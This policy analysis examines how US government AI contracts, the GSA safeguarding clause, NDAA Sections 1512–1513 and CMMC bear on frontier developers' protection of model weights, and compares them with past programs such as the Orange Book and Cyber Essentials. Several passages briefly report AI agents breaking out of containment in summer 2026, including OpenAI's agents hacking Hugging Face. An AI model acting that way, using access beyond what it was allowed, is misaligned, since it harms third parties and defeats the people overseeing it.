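Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing for some of the same models. Under OneGov, a program in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates discounts for the whole government, OpenAI offered each participating federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, starting in August 2025. According to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, prices for the most popular AI offers ran from $0.47 to $1 per agency, and agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026. Google charged $0.47 for Gemini and extended its deal again in November, as Will reported in *Google again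 extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

At these prices, the government loses several ways to influence suppliers. A percentage premium on $1 is negligible, and an agency that gets a service almost free is poorly placed to demand expensive security. It can still set minimum security requirements, but the seller's only reward for meeting them is access to government customers.

The GSA official in charge of the deals said that the introductory prices would "eventually increase". Under its next agreement, which runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, OpenAI charges by use at half the normal rate. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT* reports that the agreement includes no minimum order or spending commitment, so OpenAI is not guaranteed any revenue from it.

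OpenAI also waived its standard fee of $15 per user per month. At that fee, the roughly one million government employees who already have access would bring in $180 million a year. State, local and tribal governments can also use the agreement. They employ about 23 million people, whose fees would total about $4.1 billion a year. No seller should expect to sign up all of them, but the potential revenue helps explain why a company might accept very low prices now.

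The Pentagon made further deals in May 2026 with seven suppliers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to put AI on its classified networks. It did not immediately respond to a question about the financial terms, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026), so nobody can add up federal AI sales from the public record.

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, cited in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A $200 million award paid in full within one year would be about 0.3% of that. Anthropic's share may be unusually low, because the president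 ordered agencies in February to stop using its models. But even several times as much government business would be a small part of its sales.

### What developers will do to keep federal business

Revenue may understate the government's influence. A federal credential could help a developer win other customers, and exclusion could drive away customers it already has. Developers might then make changes that the federal contracts alone would not pay for.

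Tillipman argues that a record of government testing is a useful credential for an AI model. Agency buyers generally cannot assess a frontier model themselves, and none wants to be responsible for choosing one that later causes a major cyber incident. They can cite the testing record to defend their choice. In March 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed to support the evaluation needs of USAi, a platform on which agencies try out AI models. Within days of the June order, OpenAI promised to give the government early access to its covered models. Tillipman notes that developers had other motives for cooperating: they could help write the terms, and a working voluntary scheme is a good argument against a mandatory one.

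Better evidence about exclusion comes from Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over how the military could use its models. In court statements quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, executives said hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone was at risk. They also warned that Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the department. Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated the total harm to that year's revenue at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

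Anthropic had an interest in giving the court large numbers. Its chief executive was more reassuring in public. He wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected and applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. The court figures and his account can both be true, since a cautious contractor may drop a supplier it is legally free to keep. By October Anthropic was warning investors that the government's attitude could damage its relations with commercial customers.

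The estimates therefore suggest that exclusion can cost a developer more than its direct government sales. They do not show that exclusion makes developers comply, because Anthropic lost the business rather than drop its conditions on military use. A federal judge overturned the ban in August, but Vincent reported in September that the department was still moving its classified work to other models (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that a court victory would not bring the customer back.

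The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 tested whether poor security would put federal business at risk in the same way. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in early August that Meta had become the third major developer to disclose such a break-in, after OpenAI and Anthropic. That week the White House went over its model-testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Technology companies were also proposing ways to keep federal contracts flowing, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

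Developers were willing to talk, but the public cannot tell what they agreed to. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The testing framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Early testing takes a developer some time and may reveal dangerous abilities in a model, but it does not stop anyone from stealing the weights.

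The government kept buying AI after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. On August 31, weeks after the hack, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the portal its staff use for AI, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Officials had planned the addition for some time, and they may have obtained private assurances first. Ten days later, OpenAI announced its new OneGov agreement, which included a half-price offer on its cyber-defense tools. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* links the timing to the end of the $1 offer, so the discount is weak evidence that OpenAI was making amends for the hack.

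Other developers could see that Anthropic had lost its Pentagon business over a dispute about terms of use, while a serious failure to contain AI agents had not kept ChatGPT off the Pentagon's portal. A developer will improve its security to avoid exclusion only if it believes that weak security could get it excluded. That threat is credible when the government can turn to a better-protected supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly no higher than SL3, so an agency that required SL4 today would have to give up both companies' models or waive the requirement.

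## What government AI contracts now require

Federal terms for buying AI mostly protect the data that agencies put into a model. One law, Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, covers the developer's own model weights and training methods, but it places no duty on a developer until the Pentagon turns it into contract terms.

### The GSA clause

The most detailed civilian rule is clause 552.239-7001, which GSA issued on September 28, 2026 and put into effect on October 19. GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies use, so its standard terms apply well beyond its own purchases. It issued the clause as a class deviation, a decision that lets contracting officers depart from the published regulation for a whole category of purchases. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause is effectively policy until GSA rescinds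 it or adopts it through formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment.

GSA has had to include the clause in new solicitations since October 19, and contracting officers may add it to older contracts. GSA also planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT joined that catalog in August 2025. The update would therefore apply the clause to the leading commercial models.

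Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) sets out two tests that a purchase must pass before the clause applies. The government must be buying a large language model, or a system in which one is a material feature, and government data must go directly into the model or come out of it. The agency in the earlier example, which wants a model to draft replies to letters from the public, would pass both. A consulting firm that uses a chatbot to plan its own work for an agency would not, because the agency neither buys the chatbot nor has access to it. If a purchase fails either test, the clause is automatically deleted from the contract unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise. The clause is also deleted when the language model is an incidental part of a commercial product. Will reports that GSA settled one likely dispute by expressly covering document and productivity tools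 with built-in AI.

Government data means what an agency submits to the model and what the model returns. Contractors must protect it against unauthorized access and keep it logically separate from other customers' data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, they may generally hold it only on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorized services, unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) also lists encrypted transmission and audit logs among the requirements. Contractors may not train models on the data without express permission.

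When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the data and anything it built specifically for the government, including the weights of any model it fine-tuned (trained further) for the agency. The developer keeps its base model, the general-purpose model it also sells to other customers.

The clause sets deadlines for notifying the agency of model changes and security incidents. A contractor must give 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a model, and has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or the truthfulness of its answers. If a security incident may affect government data, the contractor must report it within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until it is resolved, and preserve evidence for 90 days. According to Mondaq (2026), reports the contractor already files under FedRAMP can satisfy the incident-reporting requirement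 if they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives them at the same time.

A contractor that materially violates the clause must also tell the agency within 72 hours of actually knowing about the violation. Because the deadline starts only then, a careless company has little reason to look for violations. The False Claims Act gives it a reason to look if it has certified that it complies.

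The government checks compliance mainly through documents. The main contractor can demonstrate compliance with its flow-down clauses, signed statements from subcontractors and records of its own inquiries. It may also submit existing FedRAMP, audit or certification documents as supporting evidence. The government may also run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, but these tests examine the model's answers, so they cannot detect an intruder on the developer's network.

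The government can suspend use of the model at any time. If it terminates an order because the contractor failed to perform, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, but Will reports that GSA capped this liability at 25% of the affected order. The cap would be $2.5 million on a $10 million order, but 25 cents on an order at the $1 price of the early OneGov offers. At that price, the threat of suspension would matter far more to the seller than the removal costs.

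### How GSA narrowed the clause

GSA wrote three versions in about seven months. Industry heavily criticized the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for its breadth. GSA presented a second draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and received more than 75 comments by the August 3 deadline. The table compares the March text with the later versions, as Mondaq and Will describe them.

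| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | A language model will process government data | The model is a material feature, and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Firms behind the main contractor | The contractor answers for every firm whose AI it provides or uses | Duties for four roles, including the model's developer | Duties for subcontractors that do AI work, so far as they handle government data |
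| Incidents to report | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any incident affecting a firm that handles government data | Incidents affecting the contract's model that may affect government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | No outright ban on foreign components | Use US systems as far as possible; disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |

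Much of the public argument was about terms on political bias. Most of the changes only made the clause easier for ordinary sellers to accept, but two also reduced what the government can demand of the companies that train the models.

The first concerns subcontractors. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft applied to developers with no government contract of their own. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews objected in his comments: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely adopted his principle. If a cloud provider runs the model and the developer never handles the agency's prompts or the model's answers, the developer can now fall outside the clause, even though it trained the model and holds other copies of the weights.

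The second is the narrower duty to report incidents. The March draft used the definition of an incident in federal information security law, which includes unlawful threats to the confidentiality of any information or information system. A theft of weights from a contractor would probably have met that definition. Under the final clause, the theft counts only if it may also affect government data. A thief who copies weights from the servers that process an agency's queries may be able to read those queries too, so the contractor would probably still have to report the theft. Someone who copies the same weights from the developer's research network may not get access to any government data, so the agency might not hear about it.

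Even the March draft, the broadest of the three, required access controls and continuous monitoring only around government data, so GSA did not abandon a plan to protect base models when it revised the clause. The agency was also trying to keep sellers in the market. A spokesperson told Will that the changes would reduce duplicated compliance work and make the clause more commercially workable.

Outside reaction was mostly favorable. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, calls the final text a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thinks parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

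### The Pentagon's AI security framework

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defense authorization act that became law on December 18, 2025, requires the secretary of defense to write a cybersecurity and physical security framework for the AI that the Defense Department acquires. The secretary must then make contractors follow it by amending the defense supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation or taking similar action.

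The section covers the AI system and the components behind it, including source code, model weights, training data and details of the development methods. The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. These are nearly all the assets and threats a frontier developer has to worry about, and the law covers them whether or not government data is involved.

The framework must require security in proportion to the risk to national security or foreign policy if somebody stole a system or tampered with it. It must give priority to the most capable systems, which may interest attackers most. The strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, command of military forces and classified information. The requirements must also suit the contractor's task where practicable,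 so a company that only hosts a model could have different duties from the one that trained it.

Congress qualified this in the same section by requiring the secretary to weigh the security benefits of new requirements against how much they would slow the development and deployment of AI. Anthropic doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years. A secretary who agreed could use the balancing test to justify leaving them out, even for the most capable models.

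The definitions leave two possible gaps. A covered entity is one that "enters into a contract or other agreement" with the department to develop, deploy, store or host the AI. This wording can include "other transaction" agreements, which many procurement rules do not cover. But if the Pentagon buys a model through a cloud provider, it may need a flow-down clause to bind the developer. The section also applies to systems the department has acquired, so a developer could argue that its next model, still in training on the same network, is not yet covered.

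Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It asked only for a progress update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The law does not require the Pentagon to publish the update, so outsiders may not learn how far the work has gone.

The plan also depends on CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors, because the new framework must build on CMMC and other existing schemes as far as feasible. But on July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the phase of CMMC that would have required independent assessments of many contractors from November 10. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) requires contracting officers to remove or revise the affected requirements. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* describes a September 3 memo that makes the suspension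 a binding purchasing instruction.

Contractors with sensitive unclassified information must still apply 110 controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, submit self-assessment scores and report cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the task force reviewing CMMC outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems.

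If the Pentagon added AI requirements to CMMC in its current state, it would rely largely on developers' self-assessments. Self-assessment may be acceptable for a rule such as keeping model weights off laptops, which an honest company can easily check. It is much weaker evidence that a developer could stop a foreign intelligence service, because the developer may not know what the service can do.

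Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) predicts that the framework will strongly influence security standards in the wider market because the Pentagon buys so much. This is plausible for defense contractors, which have few other customers of that size, but frontier developers depend on the Pentagon much less. Companies also cannot adopt the framework as an industry standard until its text is available.

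### Other security provisions in the 2026 defense act

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for the AI systems it uses. The policy must address model tampering, data leaks, supply chain attacks, model extraction (including distillation), and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The department had to report to Congress on its practices, including gaps in them, by August 31, 2026.

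This section could improve the protection of models on the Pentagon's networks. It does not require developers to protect their own copies, although the department could use what it learns when it writes contract terms.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two more provisions that bear on developers' security. Section 1533 creates a Pentagon team to set common standards for assessing AI models, including security requirements. Section 6601 directs the head of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. The NSA guidance deals most directly with the attackers that RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, and the agency knows more about these attackers than any developer does. But developers can ignore the guidance unless a contract requires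 them to follow it.

### The budget office's memo on buying AI

Memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets rules for how federal agencies buy AI. It binds sellers only through their contracts with agencies. It applies to purchases that agencies first advertised in October 2025 or later, except those for national security systems.

Under the memo, agencies must prevent sellers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without explicit consent. They must also protect privacy, avoid depending on one seller, and buy American AI where they can. The March draft of the GSA clause took its definition of American AI from the memo, and Legal 500 connects the clause's rules on exporting and deleting data to the memo's policy against dependence on a single seller.

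An agency can follow all these instructions without asking how the developer guards its base model. The memo sets minimum expectations, so an agency that wanted better protection of weights could ask for it in the solicitation. But few agencies have an obvious reason to do so, because a theft of weights would not interrupt their service.

### The June 2026 executive order

The executive order of June 2, 2026, which provides for voluntary 30-day early access to covered frontier models, works outside the ordinary purchasing process. The detailed terms were due in August, but CBS News reported that the testing framework was still unpublished in September. A company outside the White House's talks with developers could not look up how the tests would work or whether taking part might help it win a contract.

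Early testing does not strengthen the developer's defenses. If testers receive a copy of the weights, it may give attackers another target, and the testers would have to guard that copy as carefully as the developer guards its own. Testing through an API would avoid this risk.

### What Congress could add

An October 2026 Senate bill concerns frontier models in defense use, and the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 could also include new purchasing rules. Congress could use either to fix Section 1513 without designing a new system. It could set a date for the framework and state that the rules apply to a developer whose model the Pentagon buys through another company. It could also require an outside security check of the most capable models without waiting for CMMC's future to be decided.

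A deadline alone might produce a framework that is easy to finish but too weak to matter. The requirement for an outside check would be harder to meet with paperwork alone, but it would also cost more and could delay purchases. Those same objections led the Pentagon to suspend CMMC's assessments.

### Government data and developers' weights

The table compares the US instruments that deal directly with security.

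| Instrument | Whom it binds | Agencies' data | Base model weights | Developers' training systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Main contractors, and subcontractors that handle government data | Protected | Protected only where they share a system with government data | Not covered, unless government data is there |
| M-25-22 | Agencies, which pass terms on to sellers | Protected | Not covered | Not covered |
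| Section 1512 | The Pentagon | Protected in the Pentagon's AI systems | Only copies in the Pentagon's systems | Not covered |
| Section 1513 | The Pentagon now; its AI contractors once it writes the rules | Covered by the planned framework | Covered by the planned framework | Source code, training data and methods behind purchased systems |

Because of the overlap in the first row, the government gets some protection for model weights even when it asks only for data protection. A FedRAMP-authorized service needs access controls, monitoring and trained staff, which also make it harder to steal a model from the same servers.

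The benefit is limited to the authorized service. RAND points out that a developer can serve agencies through an authorized cloud without applying the full controls to its own development environment. FedScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for FedRAMP accreditation, which is often slow.

If the agency with the letters buys a model this way, an attacker who copies the weights from the developer's research network gets the same model, and every party may still have complied with the GSA clause.

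It is reasonable for the agency to protect only its own data. It knows what the data is worth, can describe how to handle it, and would suffer if it leaked. Requiring a secure research network would raise the price of the service and might leave the agency with no bidders, while most of the benefit would go to others. Section 1513 reflects a different interest, because the Pentagon is responsible for national security and can treat a foreign military's use of a stolen model as its own problem. The Pentagon therefore has a stronger case for paying to protect model weights, but it must first publish requirements that a developer can meet.

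Europe relies more on general law than on purchasing to protect model weights. The European Commission offers public bodies voluntary template clauses for buying AI, which turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including cybersecurity, into contract terms. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure, whoever the customer is. In the United Kingdom, many central government contracts require Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic defenses against common attacks. Under the British government's voluntary 2025 code of practice for AI security, developers should also protect their models. A British agency could write the code into a contract, but like an American agency, it would then have to find a way to check a developer's network that it has never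 seen.

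## What earlier purchasing rules did for security

Governments have included security requirements in their purchases since the 1980s. Three programs are documented well enough to compare: the US "Orange Book" for computer products, the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause and the CMMC scheme that grew out of it, and Britain's Cyber Essentials. Each led some suppliers to take steps they might not otherwise have taken, but the evidence that this made anyone's systems harder to break into is much weaker.

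### The Orange Book

In the 1970s the US military wanted computers that people with different security clearances could safely share. It first paid research contractors to build them. Toward the end of the decade it decided instead to publish criteria that commercial vendors could meet with their own products. The criteria came out in 1983 and became known as the Orange Book. A center inside the NSA evaluated products against them.

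*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is an insider's history of the program. Lipner reviewed the criteria before they were published and later managed a high-security project at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a large computer maker.

The Orange Book sorted products into ascending classes. At C2, users decided who could open their files, and the system kept a record of what each person did. From B1 upward, the system itself labeled information by classification and prevented programs from copying secret data to a place where someone without clearance could read it. A1, the top class, also required mathematical proof that the design was consistent with the security policy.

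The NSA's center expected vendors to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the more secure systems the military wanted. According to Lipner, its staff called B1 "training wheels". They assumed that commercial customers would want labels too.

In the seven years to 1990, the center completed 20 evaluations, 12 of them at C2. Only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. One was Honeywell's SCOMP, whose original version sold fewer than 30 copies. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

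DEC's A1 system shows how the market failed. DEC canceled the system in 1990 because the company did not expect to sell enough copies. It had conceived the system in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but full testing with outside customers began only in late 1989. By then the hardware it ran on was slow and expensive compared with DEC's newer machines, and many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations. Export controls would also have made foreign sales difficult.

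Evaluation delayed sales further. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes the NSA center's process as very time-consuming and notes that it could begin only after the vendor had built the product. Evaluations for A1, the top class, took the longest. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

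Part of the delay came from arguments about what the criteria meant. The people who wrote them had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people did the evaluations. An early draft of the criteria named IBM's RACF security product as a candidate for C2. In 1984 RACF received only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the system too much, although a competing product had it and earned C2.

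Documentation also caused friction. The Orange Book required little of it at C2, but by the mid-1980s evaluators wanted detailed design documents even for that class, so vendors hired people to write them. According to Lipner, these documents satisfied the evaluators but did nothing to guide the developers building the product. One 1988 entry in an online forum that evaluators shared with vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", a definition that vendors could not plan a budget around.

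Government buyers weakened demand further. They often asked for strong security in their requests for proposals, then relaxed or waived the requirement. This was understandable when the evaluated product cost more and did less than an ordinary one. But vendors learned from each waiver that they could win sales without the rating, so fewer paid for evaluation and secure products stayed expensive.

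In 1987 a new policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the NSA's center adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". This standard was much lower than the original goal, and vendors could meet it with their ordinary products.

Evaluations then increased, though later than the slogan's target date. The center completed 56 from 1991 to 1998, including 17 in 1994, its busiest year. Over the whole period from 1984, there were 76 evaluations: 32 at C2, 28 at B1, 15 at the higher classes and one at C1. These figures overstate the number of secure products, because vendors had several versions of the same product evaluated.

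Lipner thinks the C2 policy worked, partly because most major vendors sought a C2 rating for their standard operating systems, so an agency could hardly buy a mainstream system without one. Commercial customers received the same access controls and audit records because vendors sold them the same software. He leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway, which is plausible because any business with many users on one computer has some reason to want them.

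The features did not make the products noticeably safer. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to find and publish flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. One explanation is the difference between security functions and assurance. The National Research Council describes functions as what a product offers, such as a login, and assurance as the confidence that those functions work as intended. Evaluators could not examine every part of a complex system, so they inferred assurance from documents and development practices. A product could therefore have the required login and extensive documentation but still contain programming errors that let an attacker bypass the login.

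The program also split the market. The NSA's center accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own schemes, and a vendor that sold in both the United States and Europe had to pass two evaluations. An international system called the Common Criteria replaced these separate schemes from 1999. In 2014 its American branch announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specific features.

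Lipner concludes that the program probably did more harm than good, because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. The number of evaluations and the canceled projects support his account of weak demand. His overall conclusion is a former participant's judgment, since nobody measured what the program cost or how many intrusions it prevented.

### Defense contractors and self-attestation

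The Pentagon's later rules apply to the contractor's own network rather than to a product it sells. Clause 252.204-7012 of the defense acquisition rules covers companies that hold sensitive but unclassified military information, such as technical drawings. It gave them until the end of 2017 to apply the 110 federal security controls in SP 800-171. The Pentagon did not inspect companies before awarding a contract, and a company in effect declared that it complied by accepting the clause.

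Auditors found that many of these declarations were unreliable. Mitch and colleagues summarize a 2019 audit in which the Defense Department's inspector general found that the contractors it sampled did not consistently apply the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, managed known software flaws badly or protected sensitive information poorly. The sample was too small to show how common each problem was across the industry. But these were basic measures, and RAND's scale for AI developers includes multifactor authentication even at SL1.

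The Pentagon responded by asking for more precise statements and planning outside checks. Since late 2020, contractors have had to submit a compliance score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing control, and the lowest possible score is −203. Government assessors can examine a contractor directly, but they reach only a small fraction of the industry.

A contractor's reported score can be far from the truth. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the correct figure at −142. The company corrected its entry only in June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. The case began with a whistleblower, so it is an extreme example and is weak evidence about the average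 contractor. But it shows that a false score could stand for more than two years without the Pentagon's routine checks exposing it.

The Pentagon designed CMMC to replace such statements with inspections. The first version, published in January 2020, had five levels, each requiring an outside assessment. Small companies complained about the cost. In November 2021 the Pentagon cut the levels to three and allowed self-assessment at the lowest level and for some contracts at the middle one, which uses the 110 controls.

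The Pentagon published per-firm cost estimates with the final rule in October 2024. They cover a three-year cycle, including preparation and yearly statements that the firm still complies.

| Middle level of CMMC, cost over three years | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | About $37,000 | About $49,000 |
| Outside assessment | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |

For a small firm, an outside assessment therefore costs about $22,000 more a year than a self-assessment. If a typical breach does $2.2 million of damage, the assessment pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by one percentage point, but it is unknown whether it does.

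The CMMC cost estimates leave out the security controls themselves, because contractors were supposed to have had them since 2017. This is correct on paper, but a company that had claimed controls it did not have would need to buy them to pass an inspection, and they could cost far more than the assessor's fee. Some of the industry's complaints about CMMC were probably about having to obey the older clause that already required these controls.

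The Pentagon expected about 77,000 companies to need an outside assessment at the middle level. It began adding CMMC requirements to new contracts in November 2025, starting mostly with self-assessment. The Pentagon has suspended the next phase, which would have made outside assessments routine. Nearly nine years after the deadline for the 110 controls, the government still relies mainly on contractors' own reports that they comply.

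American health care had a similar experience, although its rules come from a statute rather than from purchasing. In the early years of HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records, the health department relied mainly on self-assessment. When it began to audit a sample of organizations, it found widespread noncompliance, and many of them lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Mitch and colleagues conclude from the defense and health cases that self-assessment alone does not ensure that companies follow the rules.

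That conclusion is well supported, but it does not mean that outside assessors prevent breaches. The Orange Book's evaluators were independent and thorough, yet attackers still found flaws in products the evaluators had passed. An outside assessor can confirm that a company has met the standard, so the value of the assessment depends on whether the standard requires the right measures and whether the assessor can recognize them.

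### Cyber Essentials

Britain asked for much less when it launched Cyber Essentials in 2014, a scheme meant to stop common attacks from the internet, such as those that exploit an old flaw in unpatched software. Its five parts are firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over who has access, and protection against malicious software. Many central government contracts that involve personal information or certain technology services have required it since October 2014.

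A company earns the basic Cyber Essentials certificate by assessing itself in a questionnaire, which an outside certification body reviews. The reviewer can spot an answer that doesn't meet the requirements, but usually can't tell if an answer is untrue. The basic certificate costs the smallest firms a few hundred pounds a year. For the higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the company's devices and scans its network.

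Researchers at Lancaster University tested the scheme's controls against 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, and found that the controls fully or partly blocked nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the controls work when a company applies them properly. It does not show how many certified companies do so, or how well the controls would work against an intelligence service that uses unknown flaws or bribes an employee.

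After a decade, only about 3% of British businesses reported having the certificate in the government's annual survey of cyber breaches, and roughly one in eight had heard of it. The survey includes many businesses that would never seek a government contract, so these figures do not measure how well the contract rule works. But they suggest that most companies will not adopt even a cheap standard unless a customer asks for it.

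The government's 2024 impact evaluation was favorable. About four in five certified organizations were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. These answers reflect what managers believed after paying for a certificate, and a manager unaware of an intruder in the network could honestly give the same answer.

Insurance data offer a better measure because they record losses. According to the government, organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place made 92% fewer insurance claims than those without them. Much of this difference may come from which organizations get certified. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year and careless ones a 5% chance, whether or not they are certified. If all the careful companies get certified and none of the careless ones do, certified companies will make 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones.

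Companies also differ in size, industry and the insurance they buy. Comparing firms that had to certify to keep a government contract with similar firms that didn't have to would give a fairer estimate of certification's effect, because the first group would include some that had never cared much about security.

A private company's rule comes closer to that test. St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the roughly 2,800 advisory businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterward. Because the rule applied to all of them, the result does not depend on careful firms volunteering. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have improved other defenses at the same time. The businesses also could not easily leave the network, which gave St. James's Place more power over them than most governments have over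 their suppliers.

### Changes in behavior, breaches and wider effects

| | Orange Book and C2 | Defense clause and CMMC | Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Government evaluators | Mostly the contractor itself | A reviewer of the company's answers; a hands-on tester for Plus |
| Did suppliers change what they did? | Yes, most major vendors sought C2 | Partly; auditors found basic controls missing | Yes among certified firms, which are a small minority |
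| Did breaches fall? | Evaluated products did no better under attack | No public measurement | Certified firms make fewer claims, for reasons that are unclear |
| Did other customers benefit? | Yes, through standard operating systems | Where government and commercial work share a network | Yes, where the certificate covers the whole company |

Suppliers responded most clearly when the government asked for something they could add to their ordinary products at a reasonable cost, as with C2 and Cyber Essentials. Vendors largely ignored the Orange Book's higher classes, which required separate products for a small market.

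Evidence about breaches is poor in all three cases. Mitch and colleagues compared security regimes in industries from nuclear power to payment cards but could not determine which approach gives the best security, because too little public information exists on how well the covered companies perform. Companies have reasons to keep breaches quiet, and governments have seldom collected the figures needed for a before-and-after comparison. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether purchasing rules have worked or failed.

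The rules' effect on a supplier's other customers depended on how easily the supplier could separate its government work. An operating system vendor saved money by selling everyone the same version. A defense contractor can keep military data on a small, well-guarded part of its network, have only that part assessed, and leave the rest unchanged. This lowers the cost of compliance and is a sensible way to protect the data, but the contractor's other customers gain little. Tillipman found that the accessibility rules of Section 508 gave suppliers the same incentive as the operating system vendor, because a single version was also cheaper than two.

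### What carries over to frontier developers

Inspection should be easier in the AI market because the United States has only a handful of frontier developers. A team that needed two months at each could examine six in a year. By comparison, the Pentagon faced a queue of 77,000 contractors, and HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, for which the health department at one point had 60 investigators. The main practical argument for self-attestation is that there are too many companies to visit, which hardly applies to frontier developers.

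A $118,000 assessment would be trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Such a company could also afford the top level of CMMC, for which the Pentagon estimated about $21 million in initial engineering costs at a larger firm. The larger burden would be changing how researchers work, for example by moving model weights to an isolated network.

Finding people who can judge the result would be harder than paying them. An assessor can verify multifactor authentication from a checklist, but deciding whether a developer's defenses would stop a foreign intelligence service requires knowledge of that service's capabilities that few commercial auditors have.

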